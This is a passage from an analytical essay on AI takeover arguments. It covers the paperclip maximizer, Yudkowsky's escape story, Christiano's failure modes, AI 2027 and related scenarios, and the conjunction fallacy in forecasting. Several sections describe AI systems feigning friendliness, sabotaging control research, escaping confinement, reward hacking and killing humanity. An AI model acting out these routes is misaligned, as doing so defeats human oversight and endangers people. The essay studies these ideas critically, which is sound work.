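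The paperclip AI might try to design a helper that hands over whatever it acquires and then stops. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep accumulating power just in case. This reverses Bostrom's use of the same reasoning to argue that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop counting them.

Gans concedes that his argument fails if a single AI can improve itself and keep its goal. He describes it as "not so much a call for complacency" as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they held. The model that Qi and colleagues trained makes those conditions look doubtful. It broke into other systems by itself, using general skills its developers had already given it, without needing a specialist in gaining power.

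Gans also assumes that a paperclip AI that holds back from creating a risky helper will be able to make at least some paperclips. If it expects people to switch it off, holding back gains it almost nothing, and creating the helper may be the better choice. His argument is more convincing for an AI deciding whether to build a smarter successor, because such an AI might be no better than its developers at passing on its goals.

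### Testing the paperclip story

We can ask the same four questions about this story as about Stevin's chain. The target claim is that a capable AI could be catastrophic even if its goal is harmless in itself. This claim doesn't depend on paperclips. The Alignment Forum entry gives a version in which an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer succeeds by vaporizing everyone who could get it.

The disaster depends on other details of the story. One is that the AI wants as much of something as it can get. If it wanted only a million paperclips and stopped once it was 99.9% sure that it had made them, it would probably be harmless. The disaster also requires that the AI give no weight to letting people stop it and be strong enough to win when they try. So the claim holds for goals other than paperclips, but only those that leave these details in place.

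The experiments on trained models independently support the idea that training can produce unwanted aims and that models will do harmful things in pursuit of a score. They don't show that an AI would be strong enough to win against humans, which the story assumes. The paperclip maximizer therefore explains well how a harmless goal could lead to harm, but it gives us no way to estimate how likely that is.

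### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how an AI might gain such an advantage. It imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, and people realize that the pattern of bright and dim is a code. After about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. Another grid arrives every ten years.

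The grids turn out to be frames of a video from a universe with five dimensions of space. By the fifth frame, physicists have worked out enough of that universe's laws to predict almost exactly what they will see. Much later, people conclude that they are living in a computer simulation and that the aliens running it are not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid too, persuade the aliens to connect them to the aliens' internet, and trick one alien into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The aliens never suspect anything. For them, three days have passed since they began speaking to the humans, while the humans have had half a billion years.

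The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky states the narrower moral that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

Critics object that the humans in the story, who stand in for an AI, have unrealistic amounts of time and computing power. The humans think roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens and have an entire universe to build computers and run experiments in. A real AI has only the hardware that people provide. The aliens have also never dealt with a weaker AI that might have taught them to be careful.

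Yudkowsky admits that one detail is artificial. He made the hardware melt whenever the humans try to build a powerful AI, because he needed people to still be around decades later. This falsehood is harmless, since without it the humans would probably have understood the message even sooner.

The claim about observations and the claim about escape need separate tests. The story's long stretches of time help readers imagine an enormous amount of thinking, and a mind that thinks more can learn more from the same data. Yudkowsky is also right that each bit can rule out, on average, no more than half of the remaining possibilities. But as the author, he decides that the physicists will succeed, and their success depends on useful data. If the aliens had sent frames from a dark room, a million years of thought would have revealed very little.

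*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, points out that two apples falling side by side show no sign of attracting each other. If they started half a metre apart, their gravity would move each of them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and the slightest breeze would hide that. Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and shelter from draughts to measure such a force. The essay also includes pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were computer graphics made without Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

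Some readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he had said only that general relativity would be under consideration, and that a superintelligence might find its equations about as simple as Newton's. They may be right, but this reading makes the claim much less impressive, because an AI with the right theory somewhere on a long list still has to find out which theory to rely on.

The claim about escape depends heavily on speed. If the humans thought only a hundred times as fast as the aliens, three alien days would give them about 300 days. That might be long enough to plan a break-in, but probably not to master alien biology and design machines from it. Other details make escape harder than it would be for a real AI. The humans receive information one bit at a time and have to work out the aliens' physics for themselves, whereas developers train language models on huge amounts of human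 writing and often give them access to the internet. We can't tell from the story which of these differences matters more.

Simulated tests by Qi and colleagues give better support to the more modest claim that an AI might escape confinement through ordinary weaknesses in computer security. Their model had nothing like the humans' speed advantage. Unlike the aliens, the researchers could read the model's written reasoning, which often expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

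## What AI takeover scenarios claim and what they can show

The paperclip maximizer and *That Alien Message* leave out almost everything about the world in which someone would build an AI. Other writers' scenarios include companies, governments and armies, and some include dates. These scenarios describe an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions against human wishes, and several end with nearly everyone dead. People who argue about how good such a scenario is often have different ideas of what its author was claiming.

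### Four claims

A writer may use an AI takeover scenario to make any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a takeover could happen, that it would work in a particular way, that one course of events is the most likely, or that takeover has a certain probability.

| Claim | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: at least one route to takeover is open. | One route whose steps are all possible together | A barrier that blocks every route |
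| Mechanism: these causes would lead to takeover in this way. | Experiments or past cases in which the causes had these effects, and an outcome that survives changes of detail | A step that fails, or a force the author left out that would stop the process |
| Modal forecast: this course is likelier than any other. | Trends that point this way, and a comparison with rival courses | A likelier rival, or events that go another way |
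| Probability: takeover by a certain date has probability p. | Sound estimates of the steps, and a forecaster whose past figures matched events | Errors in those estimates, or a poor record over many forecasts |

Refuting one story doesn't refute the existence claim, because another route may be open. It only removes that story's support.

A modal forecast can also be very improbable. If the future could take a hundred courses, one with a 2% chance and the others with just under 1% each, the first is the most likely, but there is a 98% chance that it won't happen. A forecaster can estimate the probability of takeover without describing how it would happen. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing how any of the fires will start, but they have records of past fires to work from.

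### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019. He thought a catastrophe would probably not involve a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise, and described two other ways things could go wrong.

In the first scenario, AI makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them instead of preventing crime. For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and human intentions have less and less effect on what happens. There may be no moment when everyone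 agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time.

The second kind of failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well, because people will then rely on it. It will also act friendly if its overseers give more power to systems that seem friendly. Its incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano expected this breakdown to come during a war, a cyberattack or some other shock.

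He called the result "a more realistic picture", so he was claiming more than bare possibility. But he also wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he gave no dates. His main claim was about mechanism, though he also made some loose judgements of probability. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but admitted that he didn't know how often.

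The reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained in 2026 fits the first mechanism better than the second, because its behavior seemed aimed at high scores rather than lasting influence.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI systems speed up research at a leading American company, and in early 2027 China steals the company's model. Within about a year, AI goes from automating programming to being far better than the best humans at every mental task. The company's staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of officials and executives then has to decide whether to slow down.

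The scenario has two endings. If the committee chooses to keep racing, the AI designs a successor that shares its goals, and governments and companies come to depend on it. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to hand power to a jointly designed AI, unaware that both sides' AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

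In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, co-author Eli Lifland said the group thought that people talked about takeover without working out what it would look like. They wanted to write a concrete account that others could correct. They wrote what they thought most likely on the most important matters, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and filled in other details knowing that each was improbable. Lifland recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI ends up with.

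The outline of *AI 2027* is therefore a forecast of the most likely course of events, and the details that fill its gaps are illustrative. The authors also denied trying to bring the events about. A comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a footnote in which they say they are not mixing prediction with recommendation.

Lifland gave an example of how choosing the most likely event at every step can produce a poor forecast. If there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is about a two-in-three chance of at least one such event over three years. A scenario without any would be unrealistically uneventful, but any particular surprise the authors include will probably be wrong.

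The 2027 in the title is a mode, the single likeliest year for an event. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For advanced AI, the median tends to come later than the mode, because if progress stalls, the wait could last for decades. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying.

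Journalists later mixed up the two. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. Longterm Wiki summarizes a January 2026 clarification in which the authors complained that newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had moved back about two years, from 2028 to 2030. Some of his forecasts soon moved earlier, including his median for an "automated coder", which went from late 2029 to mid-2028 according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

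Several people have scored the scenario against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In April 2026 *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It listed 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% of the prediction. It judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the next section, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because the Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects. The scenario had put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, and the group estimated the real gap at about seven months.

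These are good results for a forecast of the pace of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence for the takeover, because measurements of coding speed and computing power don't test what goals an AI will have or how governments will respond to warning signs. In December 2026, the scenario's decisive events, from the theft of the model to superintelligence, were all still due in 2027.

The group has also changed its forecast to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. This is a sensible way to separate technology from politics, but if governments intervene, a late arrival won't count against the forecast.

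### Answers to "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) had a more limited aim in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They noticed that when experts warn of human extinction, many people ask, "But how?" They answered with scenarios, which they presented as possibilities that people can work to avoid. They sorted the scenarios by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself.

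In one scenario, which nobody intends, robots become workers, then legal persons, then voters and politicians. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve. In a second, rival states give their drones fixed rules for when to retaliate, and each counterattack crosses another threshold and triggers a larger counterattack. In a third, robotics companies go to war with their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with.

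Some of the dates have already proved wrong. Critch and Tsimerman wrote that AI companies would automate most of their own research in 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers only about twice as fast, and programming is one part of the research. The mistake is harmless because the scenario would be essentially the same if its war between companies and governments started five years later.

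Taking away the robots' votes weakens the starvation scenario more. People would then keep their political majority and could protect their farms, so the scenario would need another reason why they don't, perhaps that the few people who own robots control the government. The stories also have to show, step by step, that their cases are possible, because sorting every conceivable case into five categories doesn't show that any of them is.

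The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines a story about an AI called Sable with the much stronger claim in its title. Sable makes a secret plan during a long stretch of computing, copies itself out of its company's control and spreads an engineered disease. People become dependent on AI for treatments, and the AI eventually grows powerful enough to replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events will go this way. They think the ending is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves.

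The story therefore illustrates the title's forecast of what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence. The plausibility of the steps in Sable's plan is only weak evidence for or against that forecast. The chess comparison assumes that the AI will be far more capable than we are and will act against us, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for both assumptions separately.

### Disempowerment without resistance

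A takeover could also happen gradually, without any AI planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government. In the summary Jedlička gives in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, fills the culture with its own material and runs the state without needing citizens to take part, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. This is mainly a claim about a mechanism, but a phrase Jedlička quotes, "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", makes it sound closer to a forecast.

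Jedlička objects that the people in such scenarios hardly react. When one part of society weakens, it weakens the others, and nothing counteracts the decline. In the past, people have resisted. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička expects a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Even before anyone builds a superintelligence, the expectation of one could cause an upheaval, which could change or stop AI development. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

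This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment will go smoothly, but a weaker one to the claim that it could happen, because resistance often fails. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. To prevent disempowerment, people would have to resist strongly enough, in enough countries and for long enough. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution but expect an AI-assisted security force to contain it. Whether it could is an important question about their mechanism, and historical examples from before such technology can't settle it.

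Jedlička thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in one respect, because it includes a conflict between the United States and China. He doesn't claim to have a complete model that could predict which way social forces would push.

### The case for reading scenarios as explanations

Someone who wants to defend takeover scenarios as how-possibly explanations could argue as follows:

1. Many people dismiss AI takeover because they can't see how it would happen.
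2. A causal story whose steps are all possible answers that objection.
3. People can check the steps only if the story is specific.
4. A specific story will almost certainly get some details wrong, even if its mechanism is sound.
5. If the outcome still follows after we replace a detail, getting that detail wrong doesn't count against the mechanism.
6. So we should judge the story by its steps and by how well they survive changes, and not by whether its events come true.

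The first premise describes the audience that Critch and Tsimerman had in mind. The second is true, but it requires steps that really are possible, and a step can seem possible when it isn't, like the perpetual turning of an overbalanced wheel. It is safer to rely on familiar steps, such as companies stealing secrets and governments racing each other for weapons. Nobody has yet seen an AI design a successor that shares its goals, so that step needs its own argument.

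Lifland's experience supports the third premise. His group spent some time trying to write a good ending for *AI 2027* that would still work if controlling AI took longer than a few months. They couldn't make the politics realistic, and they probably wouldn't have discovered this by discussing a slowdown in general terms.

But failing to imagine a route doesn't prove that there isn't one. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls itself a recommendation, not a prediction, and says that it is "plausible enough to aim for". A recommendation only has to be achievable and good, so events can't refute it the way they can refute a forecast of the most likely outcome.

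The fourth premise follows because each added detail makes a scenario less probable. A remark by Christiano in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* helps with the fifth. He told his audience that they could cut almost any single part of his account and some risk would remain. People can check this claim about robustness by cutting each part in turn, but a fuller check would also cut several at once, since the risk might survive the loss of any one part but not the loss of several.

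The conclusion seems right for stories meant only to show a mechanism. It also sets a demanding standard, because calling a story illustrative doesn't show that it illustrates anything real. Somebody has to change the details and see what happens.

### Objections to the explanatory reading

An author could avoid ever being wrong by calling a scenario a forecast if events match it and only an explanation if they don't. Authors can prevent this by saying beforehand which parts they expect to come true and counting misses as much as hits. The AI Futures Project has done this fairly well by publishing numerical predictions and grading them. Christiano's 2019 account has no numerical predictions to grade, but evidence could still count against it, for example if training reliably produced very capable systems that pursued the goals their developers intended, or if people kept noticing and correcting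 bad measures as AI became more powerful.

Warnings are also hard to test, because a good one may prevent what it describes, as Critch and Tsimerman hope theirs will. If no catastrophe follows, people may have listened, or there may never have been any danger. To tell which, we would have to look at what people did in response and ask whether the mechanism would have caused a catastrophe without that response.

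The explanatory reading also misdescribes authors who intend their scenarios as forecasts. Calling *AI 2027* just an illustration would ignore what Lifland said about its main points and deny the group credit for its accurate predictions. The title also gave readers reason to take the date seriously, and Lifland thinks it is one reason many focused on the year.

Treating every event in *AI 2027* as a forecast would be just as wrong. Nearly everyone dies in the race ending, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%. He thinks such an AI would need very few resources to keep people alive. Readers therefore need to ask which claim an author is making about each important part of a scenario, not only about the whole.

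A more basic objection is that an imagined case isn't evidence at all. People who write about AI risk have argued over this since at least 2015. The sceptics, much like Paul Thagard, think imagined cases can suggest what to test but only observations should change what we believe about the world. Medicine gives them a good precedent, because convincing accounts of why a drug should work have failed so often that patients are right to ask for a trial.

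The best reply is that a single example can correct too narrow a view of what is possible. Suppose someone is certain that an AI could never escape because its operators would switch it off. Then they read a story in which the AI behaves well until switching it off would shut down hospitals and power stations. The reader learns no new facts about AI, but sees a kind of case they hadn't considered. Either the story is impossible in some way they haven't noticed, or they were wrong to be certain. They should look for the impossibility, and be less certain until they find it.

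This reply justifies giving up the word "never" but not replacing it with "probably", because imagining one route gives little evidence of how often events would follow it. The sceptics are right that people tend not to look for hidden impossibilities. Their medical comparison is also compatible with using imagined cases, since doctors use accounts of how drugs work to decide which ones to test.

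### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, replace the single takeover story with an argument that has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The authors then describe four ways for humanity to survive, each of which makes one premise false, and raise a challenge to each:

- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and nobody can build an AI powerful enough to destroy us. But AI systems may help to improve AI, and millions of systems with merely human abilities might be dangerous enough.
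- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But companies and countries are racing, and each has something to gain by carrying on while the others stop.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have no wish to destroy us. But they would compete with us for resources and control, and if they simply ignored us, companies would go on building others that didn't.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But this would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years.

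The challenge to oversight is largely that small risks accumulate. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance of it doing so within a thousand years would be about 63%.

To estimate the overall danger, let t, c, a and o be the chances that the four stories succeed, in the order of the list, where each chance assumes that the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

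P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

If each of the four survival stories has a 10% chance, P(doom) is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6.25%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who puts each chance between 5% and 25%. They give a range for P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

The formula doesn't supply the numbers, but it makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who calls takeover far-fetched has to say which survival story they rely on and how sure they are of it. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out a significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. Whether it does depends on the numbers, and a critic can fairly reply that people who expect doom must be confident that four different protections will fail.

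They leave the question of which weapon or process would destroy humanity to other writers, but the answer affects their result. They define an extremely powerful AI as one that is able to threaten humanity's survival, so a reader who can't imagine how any AI could do that will assign a high probability to a technical plateau. A convincing mechanism might lower that probability. A story that shows how a takeover could happen can therefore properly influence a probability estimate, though it can't provide one by itself.

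The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete, since several superintelligent AIs might exist together and the friendly ones might restrain the rest. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth survival story and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. If the new story also had a 50% chance, it would cut the estimated risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. They doubt that they have missed much, and they compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. But we know those reasons from having been to many parties, whereas nobody has lived alongside superintelligence. The result is also an upper bound only if the true chances of the listed stories aren't too far below the assumed ones.

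### A high risk within three years

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month in its account of the Hinton Lectures. He was worried about reward hacking, which is close to the first mechanism he described in 2019. In Toronto he added a claim about probability, with a deadline of November 2029. Showing that the mechanism is possible isn't enough to support that claim.

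The word "high" makes the claim hard to score, because a 10% chance would be alarmingly high for a takeover but low for rain. Even if the claim gave a number, we might not learn much from the outcome. Suppose we trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave a 30% chance of a takeover within three years while the other gave 3%. If no takeover happened in that time, we should still give the first forecaster about 42% of our trust, because both had thought a takeover probably wouldn't happen.

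The figures from *AI Survival Stories* can't fill the gap because they cover thousands of years rather than three. They also exclude some cases that would count as a takeover, in which AI systems gain political control but leave people considerable freedom in their own lives. Supporting Christiano's claim requires estimates of how soon AI systems will be able to overpower human institutions, how likely they are to try, and how likely people are to stop them. His record on predictions we can check sooner, such as how fast AI improves or how often models cheat, would also help us decide how much weight to give his judgement.

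## Why a detailed scenario feels more likely than it is

After reading a story about an AI takeover, someone may think takeover is more likely than they had supposed. That can be reasonable if the story revealed a route they had overlooked. But psychologists have found that added detail can raise people's estimates even when it must lower the true probability.

### The flood and the earthquake

Under the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all:

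P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

For example, every future with both an earthquake and a flood includes a flood, but some futures have a flood without an earthquake.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's forecasts obey this rule. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

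That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though both events happening is necessarily less likely than a suspension alone.

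Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. We usually see only one version of a scenario too. Few readers of *AI 2027* write down how likely they think its ending is before reading the story that leads to it.

People seem to make this mistake more often when one detail could cause the other. In another experiment, 115 students considered Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. In a different version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., and 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people think about how likely the effect is given the cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening.

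Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation. When the list of possible findings included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The same effect could make an AI takeover story seem more likely if the AI has a clear reason for each move.

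### How general the mistake is

The best-known example of the fallacy describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. In one group of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The rate fell to 56% when students chose which statement to bet on, and to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale.

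Asking for numbers of people can help even more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the students' answers. The share was 25% when the question asked how many of 100 particular men fit each description, and 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

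The effect doesn't appear in every example. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran an online replication with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Some participants guessed that about 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while others guessed that about 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. A second profile described James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. For people like him, the guesses were about 18 Republicans and about 15 who were both Republicans and artists, so the effect disappeared.

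*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments reduced the error in the Linda problem and that letting people consult one another reduced it greatly, especially in groups of three. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors in judging people, but not in a game where they could calculate the odds from the colours of poker chips.

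These later studies used personality sketches and games. They give good reason to doubt that people always make the mistake, but they don't show how often it affects forecasts. The flood and Poland results are over forty years old, and a large modern replication would be useful.

### Imagining makes an event seem likelier

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of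 the team's record.

Some students also had to explain the event they imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll interpreted the results to mean that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. If so, a scenario can raise a reader's estimate of how likely an event is without giving any good reason to raise it.

In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter also found that people who imagined an event happening to them, such as being arrested, thought it more likely to happen. In a field test, householders who imagined using cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe as those who had only heard about its benefits.

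Experts can be suggestible too. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts imagine various futures for Canada, including ways in which it might break up (described by Caplan on Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

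The effect was worst among specialists Tetlock called "foxes", who are open-minded and draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but hedgehogs were quicker to dismiss odd possibilities. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that more detailed scenarios inflated the probabilities further. LeCompte is more cautious than Caplan, describing the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy as limited. Still, probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong regardless of what happened to Canada.

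An expert with that total could divide every figure by 1.58, turning a 30% chance into 19%. This would make the figures consistent, though perhaps still wrong. LeCompte reports that imagining a change raised its judged probability more than imagining no change did, so dividing every figure by the same number would still leave change overrated.

### Ten steps and forty routes

Suppose that a story has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

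0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. Someone could check every step, find each of them likely, and wrongly conclude that the story is likely too.

Now suppose that there are forty independent routes to the same kind of outcome, each with a chance of only 1%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. Each route could itself be a ten-step story, since ten steps at 63% each give about 1%. A sceptic could then be right to call every one of the forty stories far-fetched and still be wrong to call the outcome far-fetched. In the same way, an engineer who predicts that a particular valve will ruin a rocket launch will probably be wrong, even if the launch has a good chance of failing.

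Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to misjudge how likely a careful plan is to fail. When the plan succeeds, its likely steps form a single coherent story. It can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, so people may underrate failure even when it is just as probable as success. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating a probability.

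### When steps or routes depend on each other

Each 80% is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so the 11% figure doesn't assume that the steps are independent. People often multiply the chances that each step would have by itself instead. Marshall and Meins describe the probability of two events together as the product of their separate probabilities, which is correct for their poker chips but not for events that affect each other.

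In a hypothetical building project, each of ten deadlines has an 80% chance of being met when considered by itself. This could be because there is a 75% chance that the contractor is good, and a good contractor meets each deadline 98% of the time while a bad one meets it 26% of the time. The chance of meeting all ten is then about 61%, higher than if the deadlines were independent, because a contractor who has met the first few is probably a good one.

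Shared causes usually have the opposite effect on routes, lowering the chance that at least one happens. Suppose that all forty routes require a condition that has a 10% chance, and that each route has a 10% chance if the condition holds. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is just under 10%, compared with 33% if the routes were independent. Adding more routes could never raise the chance of at least one above 10%.

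| How the events are related | All ten steps, each 80% likely by itself | At least one of forty routes, each 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 33% |
| Linked by the shared causes described above | 61% | 10% |
| All happen together or not at all | 80% | 1% |
| As opposed to each other as possible | 0% | 40% |

Most routes to AI takeover require AI systems to become able to overpower human institutions. Someone who gives this a 5% chance should not give takeover more than 5%, however many routes they read about, unless the reading changes their mind about what AI systems will be able to do.

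### The many-steps error

Breaking an outcome into steps can also make it seem too unlikely. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%, and he won. A single surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should be higher. With an 80% chance at each stage, his overall chance would have been 26%.

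Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Besides forgetting to take the earlier steps into account, people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, the whole sequence has a 60% chance. Someone who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 11%, though each estimate can look reasonable on its own. People also forget that the outcome might happen even if one of the steps fails, in which case the product is the probability of only one way of reaching it.

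People can make a matching mistake with routes. Suppose each of the forty routes has a 0.1% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 4%. But a tenth of a percent can feel absurdly precise for a forecast, and someone who rounds each chance up to 1% will get 33%. Spelling out more possibilities raised the totals that Tetlock's experts gave, which suggests that this is a real danger.

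### How both sides use these points about AI

Yudkowsky used the Istanbul result to warn about futurists long before he and Soares published the story of Sable. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in "their amazing, futuristic predictions". Sceptics can make the same point about AI takeover. Any particular story in which an AI deceives its makers, escapes, gains power and wins could fail at many points, and finding it coherent is poor evidence that it will happen.

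The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided most of the detail in a 2021 report by using only six broad steps:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act with advanced skills (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
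5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

People who think the risk is much higher often turn the argument around. Soares argued in 2022 that a good outcome needs many things to go right, while there are many ways to fail. If ten things must go right and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of a good outcome is only 11%. A sceptic who describes takeover as ten such steps gets an 11% chance of disaster by the same arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't settle who is right.

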